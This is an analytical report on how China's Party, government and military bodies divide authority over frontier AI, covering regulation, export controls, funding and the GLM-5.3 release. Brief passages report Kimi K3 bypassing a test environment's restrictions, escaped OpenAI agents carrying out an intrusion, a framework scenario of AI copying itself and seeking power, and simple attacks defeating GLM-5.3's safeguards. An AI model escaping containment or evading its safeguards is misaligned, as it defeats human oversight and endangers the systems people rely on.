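# Who governs frontier AI in China: civilian Party-state bodies and the Central Military Commission

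## How does China divide civilian and military authority?

Companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek make China's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They answer to civilian regulators and ministries, which approve their products, fund part of the country's research and control exports. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are outside that system and take orders from the Central Military Commission (CMC), a small body chaired by Xi Jinping with no minister above it. It is an open question which side would end up with an AI system powerful enough to decide a contest between states, and any answer depends on who can give orders to whom.

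Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a frontier model from two years ago is ordinary today. Strategically decisive AI is a narrower term for a system strong enough to give its holder a lasting advantage over rival states or domestic rivals. It is defined by its effect on power, so a model could lead every benchmark without changing the balance between states.

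### Party, government and army

China has three parallel chains of command: the Communist Party, the government and the armed forces. The Party directs the other two, which is why writers on China often speak of a single "Party-state". The seven-man Politburo Standing Committee leads the Party. According to Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics*, the six men ranked below Xi include the premier, Li Qiang; the head of the legislature's standing committee, Zhao Leji; Cai Qi, who leads the Party's secretariat; and the executive vice-premier, Ding Xuexiang. Xi is the only one of the seven with a seat on the CMC.

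The formal government consists of the State Council, a cabinet led by the premier, and the ministries below it. The Party's control over it extends well beyond the top posts. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, the policy analyst Matt Sheehan mapped the civilian bodies that deal with AI and concluded that the Party holds real political power, exercising it either through direct reporting lines or through Party committees inside state organisations.

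The CMC has had a large staff of its own since a reorganisation in 2016. Saunders, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Central Military Commission Reforms*, counted 15 departments, commissions and offices, covering areas such as joint operations, political work, logistics, equipment and audit. Five theatre commands, each responsible for joint operations in one region, also answer to the CMC. One of the 15, the CMC Science and Technology Commission, advises on weapons development and works with the defence industry. Despite the similar name, it is separate from the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, a civilian body described below.

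### Why the CMC is not a ministry

The CMC and the State Council are peers in law. The state constitution, available in English in NPC Observer's *PRC Constitution (2018)* (2023), has a separate section for each, and the State Council and the CMC's chairperson each answer directly to the National People's Congress, the legislature. The premier nominates the ministers, and the CMC's chairperson nominates the CMC's other members. The legislature formally decides on both sets of nominees and can remove any of them. Article 89 gives the State Council "unified leadership" over its ministries and commissions, including the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, but not over the CMC. The premier therefore has no legal power to give the CMC an order or to dismiss a general from it.

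Although the constitution places the State Council and the Central Military Commission on the same level, Li Qiang, who heads the State Council, is subordinate within the Party to Xi Jinping, who chairs the Commission and is the Party's general secretary.

The clearest account of the division of work is China Daily's English text of the *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020), which has been in force since January 2021. Under Article 15, the CMC commands all the armed forces, sets military strategy, enacts military regulations, appoints and removes personnel, and decides what weapons the forces will have. Under Article 14, the State Council plans defence development, leads defence research and production, administers defence spending, and runs economic mobilisation.

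The State Council's and CMC's lists of responsibilities overlap in two areas that matter for AI. The two bodies share responsibility for defence funding. They also share responsibility for defence research and production, with the State Council leading and the CMC collaborating. Article 17 requires them to set up a mechanism for coordinating on major defence questions but does not specify who makes the final decision. Officials who saw a powerful AI system as a weapon would look to the CMC's list, while those who saw it as a product of research and industry would look to the State Council's. Articles 14 to 17 do not settle which body is responsible for a general-purpose system that is both.

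The CMC's role in lawmaking is a small sign of its rank. NPC Observer's *Military Installations Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* records that two CMC staff bodies were the principal drafters of the 2021 revision of this law on protecting military sites, and that the State Council and the CMC submitted it together. Under the constitution, the government's power to submit bills belongs to the State Council as a whole, not to individual ministries.

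China has a Ministry of National Defense, but it is not the equivalent of the Pentagon. Articles 14 to 17 of the defence law do not mention it. Saunders and colleagues describe how the 2016 reorganisation moved its foreign affairs office, which handled exchanges with other militaries, into the CMC's own staff. The ministry kept the bureau that holds news briefings. The defence minister sat on the CMC before the reorganisation, but by late October 2026 no minister did. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reported that General Zhang Shengmin was the only member besides Xi. A transfer of an AI system "to the defence ministry" would therefore mean little unless the CMC backed it.

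### One commission, two names

China formally has two CMCs, one of the Party and one of the state, with the same members. The Party's Central Committee, its body of senior officials, forms the Party CMC, and the legislature elects the state CMC. Holly Snape, who teaches politics at the University of Glasgow, writes in *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge* that the legislature votes four to six months after the Central Committee each time the membership changes. During that gap, the Party CMC can have a new chairman while the state CMC still has the old one.

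The distinction between the Party and state chairmanships of the CMC is usually a technicality, but it might matter in a crisis if two men held the posts and gave opposing orders. The state constitution has made the chairperson responsible for the CMC's work since 1982, while the Party's charter had no such clause until Xi's 2017 revisions. In Snape's reading, the missing clause left room for support to build around the state CMC chairman against the Party CMC chairman, and the revision removed that possibility.

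The formal memberships of the Party and state commissions differed again in 2026, this time because of dismissals. On 28 August the legislature's standing committee removed two generals, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, from the state CMC. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) noted that neither had yet formally lost his post in the Party's commission, but that the two structures function as a single institution. Two months later, a meeting of the Central Committee removed both men from that committee, according to *中共五中全會閉幕 張升民增選為政治局委員 34名中委及候補中委被撤銷* (2026) in the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報. Both had been under investigation since January, so the delay probably changed little in practice, but it shows that an official can keep a title in one hierarchy after losing power.

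### The chairman decides

Under the chairman responsibility system, the chairman has the final say inside the CMC. The system's wording in the constitution is less striking than its reputation. Article 93 makes the chairperson responsible for all of the commission's work, in almost the same terms that Article 86 uses to make the premier responsible for the State Council's.

A layer of detailed rules, most of them unpublished, sets the CMC apart. Snape reconstructs part of it from a Chinese journal article on the CMC's internal work rules, which Xi's first CMC revised in November 2012. The chairman must approve troop operations, senior appointments, changes in organisation, the military budget and the development or import of major weapons. He must also approve meetings and their agendas, and sign every document issued in the CMC's name. A vice-chairman needs his signature before leaving Beijing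 to inspect troops. Under further rules, lower levels must ask for instructions and report back, and inspectors check that they do. If the PLA classed an AI system as a major weapon, developing it or bringing it in from outside would presumably need Xi's personal approval.

Under Xi's two predecessors, Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, the CMC's uniformed vice-chairmen had a good deal of autonomy. The top Party and military posts were also sometimes held by different men. Jiang kept the CMC chair until 2004, two years after Hu had taken over the Party, and Deng Xiaoping chaired the CMC in the 1980s while others served as general secretary. Snape calculates that the two posts were split for more than a third of the three decades before Xi. Under the doctrine that Xi has built since 2012, the Party can have only one top representative in the military. The definition of strategically decisive AI has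 to include domestic rivals partly because a second centre of power could emerge.

It is harder to judge whether so much centralisation works. Saunders and colleagues doubted in 2019 that Xi could find time for all the decisions sent to him, and worried that officers would slow everything down by passing choices upward. Snape is more optimistic, arguing that the rules should bring Xi better information and that the reforms gave him a more direct channel to the theatre commands, so the loss of experienced generals may matter less than it appears. Snape does not claim that the arrangements work as designed, which would be very hard to establish from outside. The difference between the two accounts matters a great deal for an AI system that somebody might want to use within hours.

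### Party commissions and their offices

Civilian policy has its own bodies that span the Party and the state. A central commission is a group of senior Party leaders who set policy in one field and rank above the ministries that work in it. Its members all have other jobs, so a permanent office does the daily work. For the two commissions that matter most for AI, that office is an existing government agency.

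The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and data, and it is also the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. The same staff can therefore issue binding rules to companies as government regulators and work as a Party office for the leaders who set the policy behind those rules. The Party set up the commission in 2014 as a "leading group" and raised it to a commission in 2018. DigiChina's *China’s Cyberspace Authorities Set to Gain Clout in Reorganization* judged at the time that the change would bring more resources and more weight within the bureaucracy. The CAC also appears as a government body in routine notices. Xinhua's *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (2026) lists a new CAC deputy director, Zhang Yongjun, among the State Council's September appointments, alongside vice-ministers and other government officials.

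The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) acquired a similar double role in 2023. That year the Party's Central Committee and the State Council announced a new Central Science and Technology Commission to improve the Party's "centralised and unified leadership" of science, as the South China Morning Post's *China's Communist Party to take science and tech reins* reported. MOST became the commission's office, which the science minister, Yin Hejun, directs. Sheehan describes MOST as once mainly a state organisation but now increasingly oriented toward the Party.

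Xi chairs the CMC himself. He used to chair the cyberspace commission too, but Cai Qi, often described as his chief of staff, now does. Ding Xuexiang heads the science commission, a title that Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official urges steady, sustained sci-tech progress* (2026) used openly in January. Ding is also executive vice-premier, so MOST's Party and government lines of authority both lead to him. Cai's power comes from the Party. Ma, in *Xi Jinping's 'chief of staff' Cai Qi takes Central Party School helm*, lists him as head of its secretariat, its general office and now its school for senior officials. The CAC therefore has a route to the top that bypasses the premier.

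Xi has handed the chairs of both civilian commissions to deputies but still chairs the CMC himself, which puts the CMC closer to him than either civilian commission. Its generals, however, are no closer to him than Cai and Ding are. Zhang Shengmin, the senior serving officer, entered the Politburo only in October 2026, while Cai and Ding both sit on the Standing Committee, which ranks above it.

### What it means to "hold" a system

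There are at least five kinds of control over a technology, and a different body can have each one.

Making rules is the power to set binding conditions on how others build, sell or use a system. Paying is the power to fund it or stop funding it. Custody is physical control, which for an AI model means control of the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and of the computers that run it. Authority to use is the recognised power to order what the system is used for. The power to appoint and remove the people in charge can override the others over time, since a new director may do what the old one would not.

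This section shows how authority is divided in familiar cases, using the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) as an example of an ordinary ministry and a missile brigade as an example of an ordinary army unit. The powers below are based on the constitution, the defence law and Snape's account of the CMC's work rules.

| Power | MIIT | A missile brigade |
|---|---|---|
| Making rules | The ministry issues rules in its own field, and the State Council can annul them | The CMC enacts military regulations |
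| Paying | The State Council draws up the budget and the legislature approves it | The CMC and the State Council administer defence money together, and the CMC chairman approves the military budget |
| Custody | The ministry keeps its own offices, files and computers | The brigade keeps the missiles |
| Authority to use | The minister directs the ministry's work, within tasks that the State Council sets | The CMC commands, and its chairman approves operations |
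| Appointing and removing | The premier nominates the minister, and the State Council appoints vice-ministers | The CMC appoints officers, and its chairman approves the senior ones |

Nearly all authority over the ministry leads back to the State Council, at least on the government side, while nearly all authority over the brigade leads to the CMC's chairman, with money as a partial exception. MIIT has much less power over the companies it regulates than over its own staff. It can write rules for a telecoms firm without owning the firm's equipment or choosing its managers. A statement that a ministry "controls" an industry may refer to only one of the five powers.

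The brigade's crews have custody of the missiles but no authority to fire them. Armies work hard to keep custody and launch authority separate while making sure that lawful orders still reach the crews.

The comparison with missiles is weaker for AI in one respect. A missile is in one place at a time, but anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them exactly. A company and a military unit could therefore both have custody of the same system, each on its own computers. If several bodies had copies, the one with the most computing power to run its copy could get far more out of it than the others.

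### What outsiders can see

Published laws and rules are good evidence of formal powers but weak evidence of practice. They also cover civilian bodies better than the CMC, because civilian regulators have to publish a rule if they want companies to follow it, while the CMC can issue its orders in secret. Snape could read in full only a small number of the documents behind the chairman responsibility system. The list of decisions that need Xi's approval comes from an author's published description of the rules, not from the rules themselves.

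Official readouts, the short summaries that state media publish after meetings, are the usual way to learn who holds which Party post, but they can omit this information. For example, the Party never announced Cai Qi's move to chair the cyberspace commission. The South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping’s chief of staff is China’s new internet tsar, sources say* relied on three unnamed officials, one of whom dated the change to the first half of 2023. The readout of a meeting that July showed Cai as the most senior person present but did not mention a new chairman. Sheehan, writing three years later, treats the chairmanship as settled, and it very likely is, but repeating the claim without a new source adds no evidence beyond the three officials' accounts.

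Military appointments can be even more obscure. The Star's *China’s new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026) reports that observers identified the PLA's new theatre commanders in November 2026 from their insignia and their seats at a meeting in Beijing. If commanders at that level have to be identified this way, the lack of any public record of a military AI programme is poor evidence that none exists.

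Procurement notices, in which ministries and PLA units invite bids or name a winning supplier, provide some of the missing information. They often specify the equipment a buyer wanted and its price, but they give much less evidence of whether the purchase arrived, worked or changed anything. Units also have good reason to keep their most sensitive purchases out of public tenders, so the notices probably over-represent routine ones.

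Analysts infer how these pieces connect. Sheehan calls parts of his own map of the bureaucracy informed speculation, because turf wars between agencies are so hard to follow from abroad. Of the five powers, rule-making is the best documented in public and custody the least, since nobody is obliged to publish where a copy of a model's weights is stored.

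## Who decides whether a frontier model can be released or leave China?

Civilian bodies make both decisions. The CAC controls which AI services companies can offer to the public in mainland China, and the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs technology export controls. GLM-5.3, a model from the Beijing company Zhipu AI (known as Z.ai abroad), is a good test of how far those powers reach. Zhipu announced the model, which can write working cyberattacks without human help, in August 2026, and by mid-September anyone in the world could download it.

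### Registering a model at home

The CAC issued the main rules for chatbots and similar products, the Interim Measures on generative AI services, in 2023 with six other civilian bodies. These included MIIT, the NDRC, MOST and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The measures cover anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. If the service could sway public opinion, the provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the CAC.

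The registry is older than ChatGPT. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, traced it to a 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in a news or video feed. The Party had turned against ByteDance's news apps in 2017 because it saw their automated feeds as a threat to its power to set the agenda. Developers who register must describe how they train and use an algorithm, including the datasets, and must assess its security themselves. The public can see only a shortened version of each filing.

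TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, worked out what the security assessment for generative AI should contain. Under the requirements it published in 2024, a company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, such as threats to state power, discrimination and breaches of privacy. In a sample of 1,000 answers, at least 90 per cent must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a set that it should, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse everything. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 builds on these requirements. The CAC's provincial office reviews the application first and can test the model itself.

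Most of this concerns the text the public will read. The assessment does not cap a model's ability to attack computer networks, so a very capable hacking model could pass as long as its public version kept to the content limits.

The 2023 measures also exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company can therefore train a frontier model, keep it for its own staff and never register it. A developer with a strategically decisive system might well prefer to do that, at least for a time. Supplying a model only to an army unit would presumably be exempt too, although the measures do not mention the armed forces.

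Two broader laws leave the CMC to make separate rules, the Cybersecurity Law for protecting military networks and Article 54 of the Data Security Law for protecting military data. PLA units buy commercial models, and if one installed GLM-5.3 on its own network, the CMC's rules would govern that copy while the CAC's rules would still govern Zhipu's public chatbot. Both clauses are about networks and data, so they give the CMC no authority over a model that stays on a company's computers.

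### Guidance on losing control of AI

Chinese regulators have considered much larger dangers than forbidden content, but so far mostly in non-binding documents. TC260 published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 under the CAC's guidance. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) summarises the framework's most extreme scenario, in which a future AI could obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control.

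CNCERT, the national centre that coordinates the response to cyberattacks, led the work on version 2.0, released in September 2025. The new version describes a sudden leap in the system's intelligence before it tries to gain power. The drafters also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", which an expert commentary on the CAC's website linked to human survival. Xi took up the concern in July 2026, telling the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". A month later Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

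In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued joint guidelines on AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. According to the policy summary *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, the guidelines separate decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation and decisions that the agent may make alone. Users keep the final say in all three cases. Developers are also supposed to improve at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's misbehaviour.

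The same guidelines promote agents at least as much as they restrain them. They support a State Council target of over 70 per cent use of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027 and list 19 uses in fields such as manufacturing, finance and health care. None of the fields in the summary is military.

Binding rules may follow. In July 2026 国家标准委 (2026), the agency in charge of national standards, sent State Council departments and technical committees an order for work on a mandatory standard for the basic security of agents. In the same month, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities had begun building a safety benchmark for large models. The benchmark targets everyday faults such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), which are very different from the scenario in the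 framework.

### Stopping a company from leaving

Beijing's strongest intervention so far was against the sale of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that became famous in spring 2025 for an AI agent of the same name. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer, according to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in the Chinese magazine South Reviews. In December Meta, the American owner of Facebook, announced that it would buy Manus for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Less than two weeks later, several Chinese ministries opened an investigation.

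In April 2026, the NDRC office that reviews foreign investments for security risks prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and told the parties to undo it. In August, Manus announced that its arrangement with Meta was over and that it was independent again.

Manus and its buyer, Meta, were both headquartered outside China when the NDRC acted, so a formal order was probably only part of its leverage. Meta earns a lot from Chinese advertisers, and Manus had developed its technology in China. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that the authorities were also investigating whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export-control law. The same newspaper has reported that China extended travel curbs to leading AI specialists at private firms. These curbs address the knowledge engineers carry in their heads,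 which no export list can control.

Drawing on the Manus case, the State Council then issued new general regulations on outbound investment in June. They took effect on 1 July and tightened control over overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data. In 荣's reading, these regulations govern what a company does with its staff and shares, whereas the export list defines which technologies count as national assets.

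### Limiting access to the models

Officials also considered restricting the models directly. The Straits Times, citing three people with knowledge of the discussions, reported that MOFCOM led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu and other companies for about a month before 8 July 2026, and that NDRC officials attended. The participants discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones, and the limits might have covered open as well as closed models.

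One of the three people recalled two harsher ideas: treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the national security law, and restricting who could fund AI start-ups. The scope of any limits was still unsettled, and they might have applied only to future models.

Legal experts had already discussed a system of this kind at a round table in May, and an official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice. More advanced technology would go through a security review, and companies would have to keep the most sensitive frontier models in China or not release them publicly. Shen (2026) reports in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that some policy analysts thought in July that regulation might be about to change.

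Zhipu kept publishing models during these meetings. On 16 June it released GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, as an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at the time.

On 16 October, MOFCOM and MOST proposed something much milder than the ideas of July, a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies whose export China prohibits or restricts. Companies cannot export a prohibited technology, and they need a licence to export a restricted one. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. In 新华网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), MOFCOM's spokesperson said the decisive point is whether a restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it.

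| What a company wants to do | Treatment under the October draft |
|---|---|
| Export a large model trained on "core data", the most sensitive legal category | Prohibited |
| Export high-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, the defence industry or core government work | Prohibited |
| Export AI technology for generating malicious code | Prohibited |
| Export the core technology of a model above any one of three thresholds: 10^26 computing operations in training, 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten | Licence needed |
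| Export AI technology that helps to find software vulnerabilities | Licence needed |
| Publish a restricted AI technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| Run a restricted model in the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Sell foreigners access through an app, a website or an API (a connection for other software) | Outside the rules |
| Export technology that is already public | Outside the rules |

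A model's parameters are essentially its weights, and their number roughly indicates its size. 荣 applied the thresholds to particular models. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters, but ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so it cannot use the exemption for public technology. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and would qualify only through its top-ten ranking. But DeepSeek has already published that model's weights, so the rules would have no practical effect on this version.

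The thresholds for agents are more complicated. A licence would be required for planning technology that can split a task into at least 20 steps and meets minimum accuracy scores, or for a system in which at least 60 agents work together. Another threshold covers technology that makes fast decisions, controls at least ten units and outperforms 90 per cent of humans on standard game benchmarks. 荣 thinks this threshold is aimed at technology with military uses, but notes that it could also cover the programs that Tencent and NetEase have built to play video games.

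Registration began immediately, before the final list existed. MOFCOM's announcement (商务部, 2026) requires companies to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad or license it for use there. They must also register if a foreign party gains ownership or control of the technology, which is close to what happened with Manus. On the form, companies mainly state who is sending and receiving the technology, where it is going, what it is for and how much it will cost. None of this information would give the ministry a copy of the model or any control over how the company uses it.

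DeepSeek and MiniMax, both Chinese developers, completed the process within a week. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) quotes an account affiliated with the state broadcaster as saying that the companies had registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". That wording suggests they received permission, although the announcement describes only a registration and gives no grounds for refusing one. Officials may be treating registration and permission as the same thing in practice.

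In the same account, two lawyers who had taken part in the consultations recalled that the ministries changed some of the AI items after the first draft, and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns. The CAC similarly softened its rules on generative AI in 2023. Its draft would have required both training data and output to be "true and accurate", which Sheehan called a potentially insurmountable hurdle for chatbots. He notes that the final version was significantly less restrictive. The final export list may therefore be softer than the published version, and is unlikely to be much harsher.

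The CAC did not sign the October draft. Sheehan predicted in 2023 that the CAC's lead in AI policy would weaken as regulation moved beyond online content, its speciality, and this has happened for models leaving China.

### GLM-5.3 as a test of the controls

An exploit is a program that uses a software flaw to break into a system. Claude Mythos Preview, from the American company Anthropic, was the first AI model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own, and Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that Zhipu's new model had strong capabilities of the same kind. In simulated tests, simple techniques defeated the Zhipu model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's protected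 models.

Fasano and colleagues did the work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and has long argued for restricted release. But the US government's testing centre had already identified GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, which supports their finding.

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in August but initially held back the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners before the company released the weights under a licence that allows almost any use. In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

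The company also trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Screening and monitoring protect a service that Zhipu runs, but people who download the weights can run the model without them. The training is also easy to undo. In a November report, the US House Homeland Security Committee and a second House committee estimated that removing the safeguards takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

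The simplest explanation for the regulators' inaction is that no rule required them to act. CAC registration covers services offered to the Chinese public, the AI framework is voluntary, and large models were not yet on the draft export list. But the authorities have acted against other companies without a specific rule, and MOFCOM had been in a meeting with Zhipu weeks earlier. If a ministry had badly wanted to keep GLM-5.3 in China, an informal request would probably have been enough.

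The October draft is better evidence of what officials wanted. MOFCOM and MOST published it after the American findings on GLM-5.3 were public, and still proposed automatic licences for releasing AI technology as open source. The spokesperson called the process close to "immediate reporting and export", so a company would have to tell the ministry first but could expect no delay.

The thresholds are also a poor measure of cyber danger, because a model can be very good at hacking and still fall well below the draft's parameter limit. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, less than a sixth of that limit. The ban on technology for generating malicious code might cover a successor to GLM-5.3, which would then be ineligible for an automatic licence. However, the ministry's explanation does not make clear whether a general-purpose model that can write exploits would count as such a technology.

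Open release has powerful supporters in Beijing. The House committees cite a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and see the strategy as a way to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. The committees want Americans to use fewer Chinese models, but their account of the policy is consistent with the draft. Open models can also help with cyber defence. In July the model-sharing platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse an intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents, because more tightly restricted American models had been less useful.

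The security services' public warnings have focused on other risks. In September Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence and secret police agency, wrote about the dangers of AI in the CAC's journal. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen named two American models, Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He did not accuse anyone of using them against China. The first of his six risks was political, and concerned hostile forces using generative AI to spread rumours and harmful information. Those forces, and criminals inside China, can also use Chinese open-weight models.

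The evidence suggests that civilian regulators care most about losing control of public opinion at home and about foreigners acquiring Chinese AI companies, staff and unpublished technology. They seem willing to accept considerable cyber risk so that Chinese models can spread. They have extensive power over companies but cannot control a model once a company has published its weights, which is one practical reason for exempting technology that is already public.

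This conclusion may not hold for strategically decisive AI. A model that everyone can download gives nobody a lasting advantage, so Beijing gave up little in its contest with Washington by allowing the release of GLM-5.3. That reasoning would not apply to a system that officials thought decisive, and the July discussions of unreleased models indicate that they have at least considered keeping such a system in China. An export ban would not settle which body inside China should hold it.

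### Where the military appears

No military body signed any of the measures in the table below, and none appears in the published account of the export meetings.

| Measure | Date | Bodies in charge | What they control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures | 2023 | CAC with six others, including the NDRC, MIIT, MOST and the police ministry | AI services for the public in mainland China |
| Manus order | April 2026 | The investment review office at the NDRC | A foreign purchase of one company |
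| Guidelines on AI agents | May 2026 | CAC, NDRC and MIIT | How companies should build and use agents |
| Meetings on foreign access | June and July 2026 | MOFCOM, with the NDRC attending | Possible limits on top models |
| Draft export list | October 2026 | MOFCOM and MOST | Transfers abroad of 23 AI technologies |

The pattern goes back to the start of Chinese AI policy. Sheehan lists the bodies that issued the main governance documents from 2017 to mid-2023, and all are Party or government organisations outside the CMC.

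Under Article 20 of the Foreign Trade Law, MOFCOM and other State Council departments draw up the export list, so a military signature would not be expected. The armed forces could still have influenced the draft privately. The announcement mentions that the ministries had approval to publish the list but does not name the body that gave it. The spokesperson described consultations with industry ministries, research institutes, trade associations and major companies, and did not mention the PLA.

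If the military has a role in these decisions, it is most likely in the ban on exporting agents built for the defence industry. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) describes the ban as covering agents that serve national defence. MOFCOM would have trouble identifying those agents without help from the organisations that use them, so the PLA or the defence industry's regulator probably advises it, though this is an inference. The published rules for the investment review that stopped the Manus sale name the NDRC and MOFCOM as leaders but do not list the other members, so any military role there is also unclear.

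The military does have a formal role under the Export Control Law of 2020, which covers military goods and dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses). The law assigns export control to departments of both the State Council and the CMC, and a ban on exporting a controlled item can require the approval of both bodies. The previous revision of the technology catalogue, 商务部's *关于调整发布《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》的公告* (2025), moved any dual-use technology on it into the export-control system.

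If the government classified a frontier model as a dual-use item, the CMC could have a legal say in whether it left China. In the October draft, the ministries instead placed large models on the ordinary technology list, where civilian bodies make that decision.

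## Who pays for frontier AI and who coordinates it?

Private companies appear to pay for most of the training of China's frontier models. The state pays for much of the supporting research, chip factories and data centres, and provides cheap loans. The NDRC has coordinated civilian AI policy since 2023, although the government has never announced this role. The PLA funds AI through separate channels, and its spending is much harder to measure.

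### From MOST to the NDRC

In 2017 the State Council published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Sheehan thinks MOST was probably the plan's main author, and it led the implementation. The ministry set up advisory committees and directed money to research, while the CAC had only a marginal role. Officials then saw AI mainly as a set of separate applications, such as facial and speech recognition, so a research ministry was a natural choice to lead the work.

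According to the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, China's leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and relax it when they feel behind. By 2020 Chinese firms dominated facial recognition, and recommendation algorithms were selecting what hundreds of millions of people read. The CAC wrote the rules for those algorithms and then for deepfakes, taking the lead from MOST. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 then showed that Chinese developers had fallen behind, and China's economy grew by only about 3 per cent that year.

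The leadership responded by asking the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries. Sheehan has heard that one of its vice-chairs leads a working group drawn from several departments, but he cannot confirm this. The best documentary evidence of the NDRC's role is the order of signatures on the 2023 generative AI measures, where it comes second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies. Signature order is a rough guide to influence in the Chinese bureaucracy, so this shows that the NDRC had gained influence, but not that it could overrule other bodies.

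According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), the NDRC appears to rely on task forces that borrow staff from other ministries and local planning offices. It also reportedly houses the office of a leading group on the chip industry. Huang Ru, a microelectronics scientist and NDRC vice-chair, runs the AI part of that office.

The NDRC was a plausible choice because it already had power over funding and was building the country's computing infrastructure. It also has several patrons. Vice-Premier He Lifeng helped run it from 2014 to 2022, and his protégé Zheng Shanjie runs it now. Ding Xuexiang oversees it as part of his government portfolio, and Li Qiang ranks above both He and Ding in the State Council. Sheehan says he does not know the combined effect of these ties.

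### AI Plus and the new five-year plan

The NDRC's most visible AI task is "AI Plus", a campaign to spread AI through the whole economy. Party leaders took up the slogan at their annual economic conference in December 2024. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment still described it as a "policy meme", a slogan that did not divide the work between ministries. That August the State Council turned the slogan into a plan and chose the NDRC to lead the work. The plan set the 70 per cent target for AI agents and smart devices.

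Much of the spending is local. Liaoning, a heavy-industry province, aims to build a 100-billion-yuan AI industry by 2027. Despite their debts, local governments and state-owned companies rushed to install DeepSeek's models in 2025, partly because officials wanted to show they were following the leadership's priorities. This spending pays for applications of existing models and funds little training of new ones.

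The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, sets policy until 2030. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of short assessments, the economist Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, highlighted the plan's computing measures. The government will build national hubs, explore "ultra-large" clusters, lease computing power, buy computing services, and try to cut costs for smaller firms.

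Computing gets so much attention, according to Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, because American export controls limit China's supply of advanced chips and many of the chips it has are in small, scattered data centres. Some local governments built these centres to meet official targets, with little regard for demand. Only about 28 per cent of Chinese computing use is in the cloud, by a state think tank's estimate, compared with roughly 60 per cent in the United States. The plan would pool capacity in a national network, rein in local building and move organisations onto large public clouds such as Alibaba's and Huawei's.

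The plan is cautious about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, and proposes only to "explore" its development. The writer Johanna Costigan notes in the same collection that officials have steered companies toward present uses of AI. Triolo regards modern five-year plans as high-level guidance, so the document is a better sign of where money will go than of how much there will be.

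### What the science commission decides

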